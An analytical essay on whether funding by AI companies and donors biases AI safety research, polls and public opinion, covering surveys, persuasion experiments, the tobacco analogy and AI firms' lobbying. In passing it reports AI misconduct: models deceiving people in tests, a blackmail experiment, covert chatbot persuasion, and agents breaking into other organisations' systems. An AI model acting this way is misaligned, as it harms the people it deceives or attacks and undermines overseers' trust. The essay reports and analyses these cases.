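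Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* that "funding bias" is not a distinct kind of bias and that nobody has identified a clear mechanism for it. The first point is useful because money affects results only through choices people make about the research. The second seems too strong, since Oostrom traced most of the gap in psychiatric drug trials to selective publication. A study of AI safety research should therefore look for specific choices, such as using easier tests or leaving results unpublished, as well as comparing results between funders.

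### Favourable to whom?

A favourable result is harder to define in AI safety research than in drug research, where it usually means that the sponsor's product works. If researchers found that an Anthropic model deceives people in a test, the result could embarrass Anthropic and please its competitors. But it could also strengthen the case for the stricter safeguards Anthropic has campaigned for, and reassure a philanthropy that it was right to fund research on deception.

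If a study ignores these differences, opposite biases can cancel out. Imagine that 60% of independent papers are reassuring about AI. Half of the sponsored papers have sponsors who gain from reassurance, and 80% of those are reassuring. The other half have sponsors who gain from alarm, and only 40% of those are reassuring. Overall, 60% of the sponsored papers are reassuring, the same share as for the independent ones. The study would find no effect, even though each group's papers leaned toward its sponsors' interests by 20 percentage points.

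Readers could avoid this problem by recording what each paper says instead of whether it is favourable. They could record how serious it says the risk is, whether it blames the model, the user or the company, and what remedy it recommends. Before anyone saw the results, the study's authors would publish a list of the answers they expected each sponsor to prefer. They might not agree on every sponsor, and they should leave out cases where nobody can predict the answer confidently.

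Research on chatbots and teenagers would be a sensible place to start. A company that sells a chatbot benefits if studies find it safe for teenagers, and OpenAI's $5 million programme will soon produce studies to compare with independent ones. But at up to $1 million per project, the programme may fund only a handful, far fewer than 79.

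## Whether funding changes what the public believes

No known study has measured whether research paid for by AI companies, their owners or philanthropists worried about AI changed what the public believes. Researchers would have to find out who had come across the work, measure how those people's beliefs changed, and compare them with similar people who had not come across it.

The indirect evidence comes from polls and experiments. Polls measure beliefs, but pollsters rarely know which studies or advertisements a person has seen. Experimenters control what people see, but they usually prepare the material themselves and show it to people who have agreed to take part.

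### How small an effect could be

Funded material may have much less effect in everyday life than in an experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which chatbots covertly tried to shift people's political attitudes for eight weeks. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The messages were about politics in general, not AI safety, and the two kinds of persuasion differed in openness as well as setting. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a large effect in a survey experiment would carry over to everyday life.

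A one-point shift would mean more than two and a half million American adults changing their minds, but an ordinary poll could not detect it. By the same formula as for comparing AI safety papers, detecting a shift from 50% to 51% would take roughly this many people in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,200

Questioning the same people before and after would reduce the number of people needed, because earlier answers help predict later ones. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that questioned mostly the same Americans twice, four months apart. Their two answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64. With that correlation, adjusting for the first answer would cut the number needed to about 23,000 per group. A campaign with tens of millions of dollars could afford a study of that size, though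 it would be expensive for a university.

### Polls while spending grew

Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 31% to 39%, on a question about society. But Gallup's figure was 40% in 2023, before today's big campaign groups existed, so part of the rise is a return to an earlier level.

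Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that found 64%. YouGov (2026) reported 71% in early May on a similar question. Differences of this size between pollsters are normal, so comparing answers to the same pollster's question over time is safer.

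Trust in AI companies is low, but not in every respect. In a poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults said the companies were encouraging AI use to give themselves more power, and 71% said the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances.

| Poll | Question | Result | Sample and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Whether "AI will do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in daily life | More harm: 44%, then 55% | US adults; published April 2025 and March 2026 |
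| Quinnipiac University | Whether the people leading AI development "represent your interests" | Do not: 37%, then 47% | Same polls |
| Quinnipiac University | Whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not" | Not enough: 69%, then 74% | Same polls |
| Gallup | How far people trust businesses to use AI responsibly | "A lot" or "some": 31%, then 27% | US adults; 2025 and 2026 |
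| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether AI's impact on the US over ten years will be positive or negative | Negative: 42%, then 39% | 1,330 adults, February–March 2026; 1,320 adults, June–July 2026 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether government regulation of AI so far is "too little", "too much" or about right | Too little: 65%, then 68% | Same polls |
| Pew Research Center | How fast AI is advancing | Too quickly: 63% | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 |
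| CBS News | Whether AI companies encourage its use to "give themselves more power" | Yes: 78% | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 May 2026 |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | How fast AI is developing | Too fast: 64% | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 |

Few of these questions concern catastrophic risk. The AP-NORC poll comes closest, with about eight in ten adults saying it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 24% named AI without prompting. The samples are about 300 people, so the margin of error is roughly five points either way.

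*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to demand AI regulation. The aim was to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs came first and those about existential risk, such as human extinction, came last. Because people were judging how compelling the messages were, the result doesn't show that they worry least about existential risk.

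The test therefore ranked messages by how well they might spur action. Someone could believe that AI may kill everyone and still doubt that a petition would help. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. They write that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24 in their results.

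In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, reports that a year later just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. The difference may reflect growing worry, or it may arise because the second poll covered different countries and asked about the future.

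Polls are also funded research, and interested parties pay for many of them. Ipsos (2026) surveyed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a survey of 2,000 Americans, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). A sponsor can get a more convenient answer just by choosing the question. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful in future and 39% more harmful, a much more positive result than Quinnipiac's. It also reports that fewer people felt worried about AI than three years earlier. These results could all be accurate, because the pollsters asked different people different questions.

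### Why rising distrust doesn't show that the spending failed

The owners of AI companies began spending heavily on campaigns in the second half of 2025, and opinion of AI got worse. The share of people expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 44% to the 55% that Quinnipiac found. That rise isn't enough to judge whether the campaigns worked, because nobody knows what the share would have been without them. If it would have risen to 60%, the campaigns were a modest success. If it would have reached only 50%, they may have backfired, or donors on the other side may have paid for more persuasive warnings.

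Anthropic gave Public First Action its first $20 million in February 2026, weeks before Quinnipiac published its second poll, so that gift probably explains little of the rise. Between February and September, the campaign groups spent much more, AI agents caused several well-publicised incidents, and company leaders called for a slowdown. Yet the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's September poll. The comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, but it gives no sign of a large shift in either direction.

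Some campaigns also had narrower aims than improving AI's image. Build American AI, for example, paid influencers to warn about China. In a September AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said that competing with China should be a high priority for AI policy. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, there is no way to tell whether the influencers raised that number.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

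Some critics argue that stories about AI wiping out humanity distract people from the harm it already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a comparison group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

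The table gives the average effect of reading about existential risk. The third experiment was the largest and repeated questions from the first two. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Belief | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
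| AI is capable of causing immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, by about 6 or 7% of the scale. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the third. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

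This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which one fear drives out another in a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a funder can't spend the same grant on two dangers, even though a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open how such stories affect funding and the attention of regulators.

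A live event at Harvard produced a larger shift. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk if companies developed advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% before a talk and two-sided conversation on the subject to 70% afterwards, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. But people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Asking them again after several months would be more informative.

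### Naming the funder

Experiments in medicine show that people react to a sponsor's name. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. Disclosure made the doctors more sceptical of rigorous company trials as well as weak ones, so it did not necessarily make their judgements more accurate.

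The public seems to react similarly. In *Perceived Conflict of Interest in Health Science Partnerships* (2017), Besley and colleagues described hypothetical research partnerships to volunteers and found that including a company made the research seem less legitimate.

No published experiment seems to attach an AI company's name to a finding about AI safety. The medical results suggest that OpenAI's name would have made parents' groups more cautious about its child-safety coalition, as it did for at least two groups that withdrew. A philanthropy's name might have less effect. Few readers know that Coefficient Giving's main donor invested early in Anthropic, so a disclosure would have to name the funder and explain the connection.

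### Staged disagreement among experts

Climate research offers a more direct test of the tobacco companies' strategy of making scientists seem divided. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden et al., 2017) reports an experiment with 2,167 Americans. Some learned that 97% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, and their estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 20 percentage points. Others saw a petition said to be signed by more than 31,000 scientists who rejected the danger, and their estimates fell by about nine points. When people saw the 97% figure and then the petition, the two effects almost cancelled out.

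People who were warned in detail about the petition beforehand kept about two thirds of the gain from the 97% message. *Neutralizing Misinformation through Inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) found a similar pattern with news articles that gave contrarian scientists the same prominence as mainstream ones. The articles lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement, but explaining the technique beforehand protected them.

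These experiments show that an apparent dispute can change what people think scientists believe, at least for a short time. They apply less well to AI because AI experts do disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most over the next five years. Only 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. A reporter who quotes two AI researchers with opposite views is therefore often describing the field accurately. A company would not need to invent disagreement about AI risk in general, but it could still exaggerate disagreement on a narrower question where the evidence was strong.

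### From research to the public through other people

Few people read research papers, so funded work would mostly reach the public through journalists, officials and experts. Some evidence supports parts of this route. Studies of social media that have company ties get about twice as much attention as those without, including in news stories and policy documents. Scientists also retain some authority with the public, though it seems to have weakened. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 49% of adults said they would be extremely or very likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it, down from 63% in 2020.

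There is much less evidence for the last step, that funding changes what the public believes. One YouTube video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment drew 10 million views, but a view count doesn't show what anyone believed afterwards. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at internet searches and found that those for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several heavily covered events, including the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots.

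The institute's letter is a useful case because wealthy donors helped fund the institute and journalists brought the letter to millions of people. The search data suggest that it made few of them want to know more. But people can change their minds without searching for anything, and the letter may have mattered more to officials than to the public.

Researchers could test the whole route from funding to public belief by following one funded study from publication to the news. They could survey readers of newspapers that covered it and readers of similar newspapers that did not, ideally before and after the stories appeared. Editors don't choose stories at random, so the best test would compare newspapers in the same chain, where some carried the story and others dropped it for lack of space.

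### Other reasons for opinion to change

Personal experience with AI, rather than funding, could explain some of what the public believes. In an Annenberg survey in June and July 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month said its effect on the US would be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. But Quinnipiac found that expectations of harm rose while the share of people who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, the opposite of what we would expect if use simply made people like AI. People who already like AI may just use it more, or bad news may have outweighed good experiences. The change among young adults is especially hard to attribute to unfamiliarity. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, the largest increase in any age group.

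Fear of job losses fits the timing better. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% between Quinnipiac's two polls. AI companies' leaders contributed to this by publicly predicting job losses, which they could do without funding research.

Opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, while people's overall view of AI hardly changed. Opposition rose by 12 points even among heavy users of AI, so a general dislike of AI is unlikely to be the main cause. Household bills are a more likely one. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses.

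Incidents can also move opinion quickly. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (July 2025) predicted that a single scandal involving children could swing opinion sharply. Reports of teenagers' suicides came in August, and the rise in searches for "AI regulation" suggests that these reports caught people's attention in a way that warnings about extinction had not.

None of these causes is completely separate from funding. Donors pay some of the journalists who report on AI incidents and some of the researchers who investigate them, so an incident may become famous partly because of a grant. Researchers could separate the effect of funded material from the effect of the incidents by studying a campaign that reached only some towns, since residents of all the towns would have heard about the same suicides and layoffs.

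## Whether AI firms gain from doubt or from alarm

It is unclear what an AI company would want people to believe about AI safety if it tried to influence them. Some critics think AI companies gain from doubt about whether AI is dangerous, as tobacco companies gained from doubt about whether smoking was. Others think AI companies gain from alarm, partly because a company that warns its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is powerful.

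### The tobacco analogy

Abdalla and Abdalla drew the best-known comparison between technology companies and tobacco companies. They took four goals from histories of tobacco funding and looked for similar behaviour among technology companies: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to influence the questions scientists ask and to find sympathetic academics. For example, the tobacco industry's research council boasted in 1986 that its support had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers, and Google later advertised that it had released more than 200 papers on responsible AI.

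Abdalla and Abdalla gave two reasons for comparing technology companies to tobacco companies. Researchers can learn from tobacco's history what to look for, and readers' disgust at tobacco money might make them more critical of technology money. The second reason is candid, but disgust at tobacco money is not evidence against technology money. They also argued that company money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to. They noted that Google had used much the same argument when it dismissed a critical nonprofit's work because the nonprofit was funded by Oracle, another technology company.

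The New Statesman (2021) reported that some researchers welcomed the analogy, but that academics at another conference had rejected the paper. Some people who warn about AI catastrophe have taken an interest in the paper. The Future of Life Institute interviewed Mohamed Abdalla on its podcast, and Max Tegmark recommended the paper to the journalist David Sirota (Sirota, in *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco*).

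One objection is that AI is not much like a cigarette. The anti-smoking charity ASH makes this point about social media in *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point*, noting that tobacco kills nearly two thirds of its long-term users. But ASH adds that one of the politicians behind such comparisons was talking about the companies' tactics, not their products, and companies with different products can still use similar tactics. A more serious difference is that tobacco executives asked for more research after their own scientists had found strong evidence of harm, whereas an AI executive who says that nobody knows how dangerous superintelligence would be may be right.

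### When asking for evidence causes delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give a more precise version of the argument about doubt. They accept that governments need evidence, but argue that companies hold much of it and that some harms are hard to measure before they happen. A government that waits for strong evidence before it regulates may therefore never get that evidence.

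Their examples include California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued against new rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. To show how familiar these arguments are, Casper and colleagues printed three unattributed quotations and asked readers to guess the subject of each. One came from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change and one from a 2024 letter about AI.

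The quotations sound alike, but people also use the same words when the evidence really is weak. The test would be whether the speaker already had stronger evidence or had prevented someone from collecting it.

Casper and colleagues also criticised a 2024 article by 17 researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Five of the authors listed their university posts but not their ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them.

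This was a clear failure of disclosure in a policy article, but it is much weaker evidence that the companies shaped the argument, since Casper and colleagues identified no such ties for the other 12 authors. The article also asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and supported incident reporting and a registry.

Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what a company may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how it operates, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. This distinction helps in judging a company's request for more research, which is probably sincere if the company also supports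 rules that would make it hand over its data. A company that opposes those rules too is helping to block the evidence it asks for.

### What 100 news articles can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues catalogued ways AI companies influence governments and public debate. Regulatory capture means that officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. The team described 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, funding research and playing down harms, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles.

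The sample of 100 articles was not fully systematic. The team sampled 75 from Reuters coverage of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. It drew the other 25 from articles that researchers had shared in a private forum because they concerned influence on regulation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* incorrectly describes all 100 as coverage of those four events.

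| | 25 articles from the forum | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles reporting lobbying | 10 (40%) | 2 (3%) |
| Articles reporting officials and companies swapping staff | 6 (24%) | 4 (5%) |
| Articles with no capture | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying was about 15 times as common in the forum's articles as in those from Reuters, but neither source's coverage shows how much companies lobby. Routine lobbying happens every week and is rarely reported, while lawsuits over copyright or privacy are. This difference in coverage may be why disregard for existing laws was among the most common mechanisms in the study.

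The coding was also difficult. Two team members read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't show that readers outside the team, which had designed the categories, would have chosen the same labels.

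News reports are weaker still as evidence of intent. The most common justification the team found, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. An executive who says this may believe it or may be manipulating the public, and readers usually can't tell which from a Reuters story.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure the extent of capture or show how it affected regulation. They still urge the public to treat capture as an emergency, but a list of reported cases is not enough to support that claim. The list is useful because it shows the variety of methods in use, which later researchers can count in better sources, such as lobbying records.

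### The case that alarm is good for business

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making. He writes that tobacco companies asked for more evidence of present harm, while AI companies point to enormous future dangers. In his view, this leads politicians to worry less about discrimination and deepfakes, and to conclude that only the companies can control what they have built.

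Kayser-Bril's main example is from 2023, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act. In March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new models, but none of them paused. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's words and soon afterwards praised the voluntary rules companies had agreed to in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

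The order of events is suggestive, but von der Leyen may have had other reasons, and the EU still passed the Act in March 2024. Musk's behaviour does look inconsistent, since he founded an AI company the same year as the letter. But his behaviour is weaker evidence about the industry, because a campaign group organised the letter and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that slowing AI made little sense at the time. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found no reliable sign that reading about extinction made people worry less about present harms, though politicians with limited time may react differently.

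Warnings can also serve as advertising. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it worried cryptographers enough for them to form an emergency review group. A customer could reasonably read this as proof that Anthropic's models are very good at mathematics. Cryptographers also needed to know about the attack, so the benefit to Anthropic is not a reason to think the warning was false.

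David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals for regulation "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies can afford to comply with the rules and start-ups cannot. If audits and risk assessments cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, but a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Legislators can largely avoid this problem by exempting small companies, as Illinois did in its audit law. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, and an exemption could leave some of those unregulated.

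In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replies that he was worried long before he had a company to protect, citing research on AI's risks that he took part in during 2016, five years before Anthropic began. Jaan Tallinn's concern also predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. The worry therefore can't have started as a marketing plan for these companies. But a person who has sincerely held a belief for years can still favour the version that suits their business once the belief becomes profitable.

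Many people who worry about AI safety also want nothing to do with AI companies. In October 2026, Transformer published a message no AI company would pay for, in a headline quoting Yoshua Bengio: "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

### What each account predicts

A company that gains from doubt would behave differently from one that gains from alarm. It helps to compare both with a sincerely worried company, because its warnings would sound the same as strategic ones.

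| | A company that gains from doubt | A company that gains from alarm | A company that is sincerely worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reassuring results and calls for more study | Dramatic studies of future dangers, few of present harms | Studies of any serious risk, including ones that could stop a product |
| Lobbying | Against binding rules until the evidence is stronger | For rules it already meets and competitors would struggle with | For rules that restrict it, even if a competitor benefits |
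| Disclosures | Keeps failures private | Publicises failures that make its models look powerful | Publishes embarrassing failures as well as impressive ones |
| Grantees | Researchers whose methods tend to find little harm | Researchers who study catastrophe | Researchers likely to find problems, including its critics |

OpenAI's grants don't fit neatly into any of the columns. The company has funded work on AI escaping human control and studies of teenagers, but none of its 14 policy grants mentioned companies' liability for harm. Lobbying is a better test than grants because a company that asks for a law has to say what it wants the law to do.

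### The calls to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general idea. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

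A second round followed on 30 November. Amodei asked for laws requiring risk assessments and audits, government power to block dangerous models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement on human control, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation.

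These calls are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI companies manufacture doubt about catastrophic risk. A company following the tobacco strategy would have said that the evidence was too weak to act on. Amodei instead argued that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

The calls for a slowdown fit the idea that AI firms gain from alarm better than the idea that they gain from doubt, but not perfectly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which Karpf says was winning the race and did not delay its stock-market listing. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front. OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, therefore had a good reason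 to object, but Altman agreed almost at once. Gains from alarm can explain both companies' support only if they feared smaller competitors more than each other.

The theory that companies raise the alarm to win voluntary rules also fits only part of the evidence. It fits the White House accord but not Amodei's second essay, in which he wrote that only a law could ensure that every company complied. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want such laws to block new competitors. That is possible, but it is a different theory from Kayser-Bril's, and someone who switches between the two can explain any result.

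If alarm was a lobbying strategy, it was not going well. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that lawmakers and the White House saw the companies' leaders as a growing political liability. By early December, Congress had passed none of the laws those leaders wanted. This lack of success does not rule out that alarm was a strategy.

The tobacco companies' private files contradicted their public statements, but so far the AI companies' private views seem to match their public warnings or go further. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their best internal models were no longer safe to release. Amodei confirmed part of the report, writing that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A delay is better evidence of worry than an essay because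 the company gives something up, though outsiders can't tell how much. No court has yet forced these companies to hand over files on the subject, so the comparison with tobacco is incomplete.

Brockman's part is the hardest to explain. He signed a memo calling for limits on superintelligence after helping to fund Leading the Future, which campaigned against Alex Bores, co-author of New York's AI safety law. These positions could be consistent if he prefers one national law to many state ones. But he has opposed AI safety laws more concretely through his funding than he has supported them by signing the memo.

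Leaders who called for a slowdown should not necessarily write the rules, even if all of them were sincere. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argued that the US needs to regulate AI but shouldn't leave the design to Anthropic and OpenAI. A practical reason, according to Karpf, is that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic but earns a fraction of its employees' pay will eventually apply for a job there.

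### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic found itself on the defensive, though one might have expected safety advocates to welcome the bill.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court. Outside evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would check the companies' models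 and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state AI laws, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found the draft weaker in several ways. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. The court would be required to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it in use. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

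Hashim also found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research. A safety group said that an earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft fits poorly with Sacks's theory, because a company that wanted to shut out start-ups would ask for expensive, demanding audits, and Anthropic's draft would have allowed cheap ones. It fits equally poorly with the view that Amodei's essays show what Anthropic asks for in private. In September he wrote that AI might soon cause catastrophic damage, while his staff circulated a draft that would have made a dangerous model very hard to stop.

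The draft's demand for strong proof before the government could act looks more like the tobacco strategy. But the draft also included outside evaluation and incident reporting, the kinds of process rules that Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt first. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying limits on what companies may do. By their standard, the worst parts of the draft are probably those that would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, because those laws produce evidence.

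Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to turn into legal language. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of a power to block models, and he promised to revise the section on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

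Mowshowitz answered that a dangerous model may do irreversible damage while a court deliberates, so the government should be able to act first and argue afterwards. He added that the government had in practice already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, without a formal procedure. That suggests a simpler motive than doubt or alarm, which is that Anthropic had received one sudden government order and wanted protection from the next. A company can sincerely fear both AI and its regulator, and in this draft fear of the regulator seems to have mattered more.

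### Companies that do both

The two accounts conflict much less when companies and risks are considered separately, because one company can express doubt about addiction, raise the alarm about superintelligence and lobby against state regulation in the same year. Kayser-Bril himself notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. YouTube belongs to Google, whose AI laboratory was soon supporting a global agreement to keep AI under human control. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that Google was also among the companies lobbying Congress to override state AI rules.

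OpenAI's leaders warn about superintelligence, but the company sponsored a ballot measure that critics said would limit families' ability to sue over chatbots. Anonymous sources also accused it of avoiding research on economic harm. Anthropic's leaders give similar warnings about catastrophe but have been more willing to predict economic disruption.

Legal liability may explain part of this pattern. A teenager's family can sue over harm from a chatbot, and the company's own research may become evidence against it. Talking about human extinction carries little legal risk, because nobody can sue over something that has not happened. If this is right, companies should be most open about hypothetical harms, most guarded about harms with identifiable victims, and more guarded about any danger once it starts to injure people. OpenAI's published list of misbehaving agents counts somewhat against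 this prediction, because some of those agents had already broken into other organisations' systems.

### When silence and warning both count as guilt

An account of AI companies' motives can easily be made to fit anything they do. If a company publishes a frightening result, this can be read as advertising its power, and if it doesn't, as hiding the danger. Support for strict rules can be read as an attempt to crush start-ups, and support for weak ones as an attempt to escape oversight. Birhane and colleagues' list has some of this problem, since it includes exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its harms, and posing as a guardian of safety "without meaningful actions". Companies do all of these things, so the list is a fair catalogue, but it can't show whether a particular company is manipulating the public, because nearly anything the company says could fit one of the entries.

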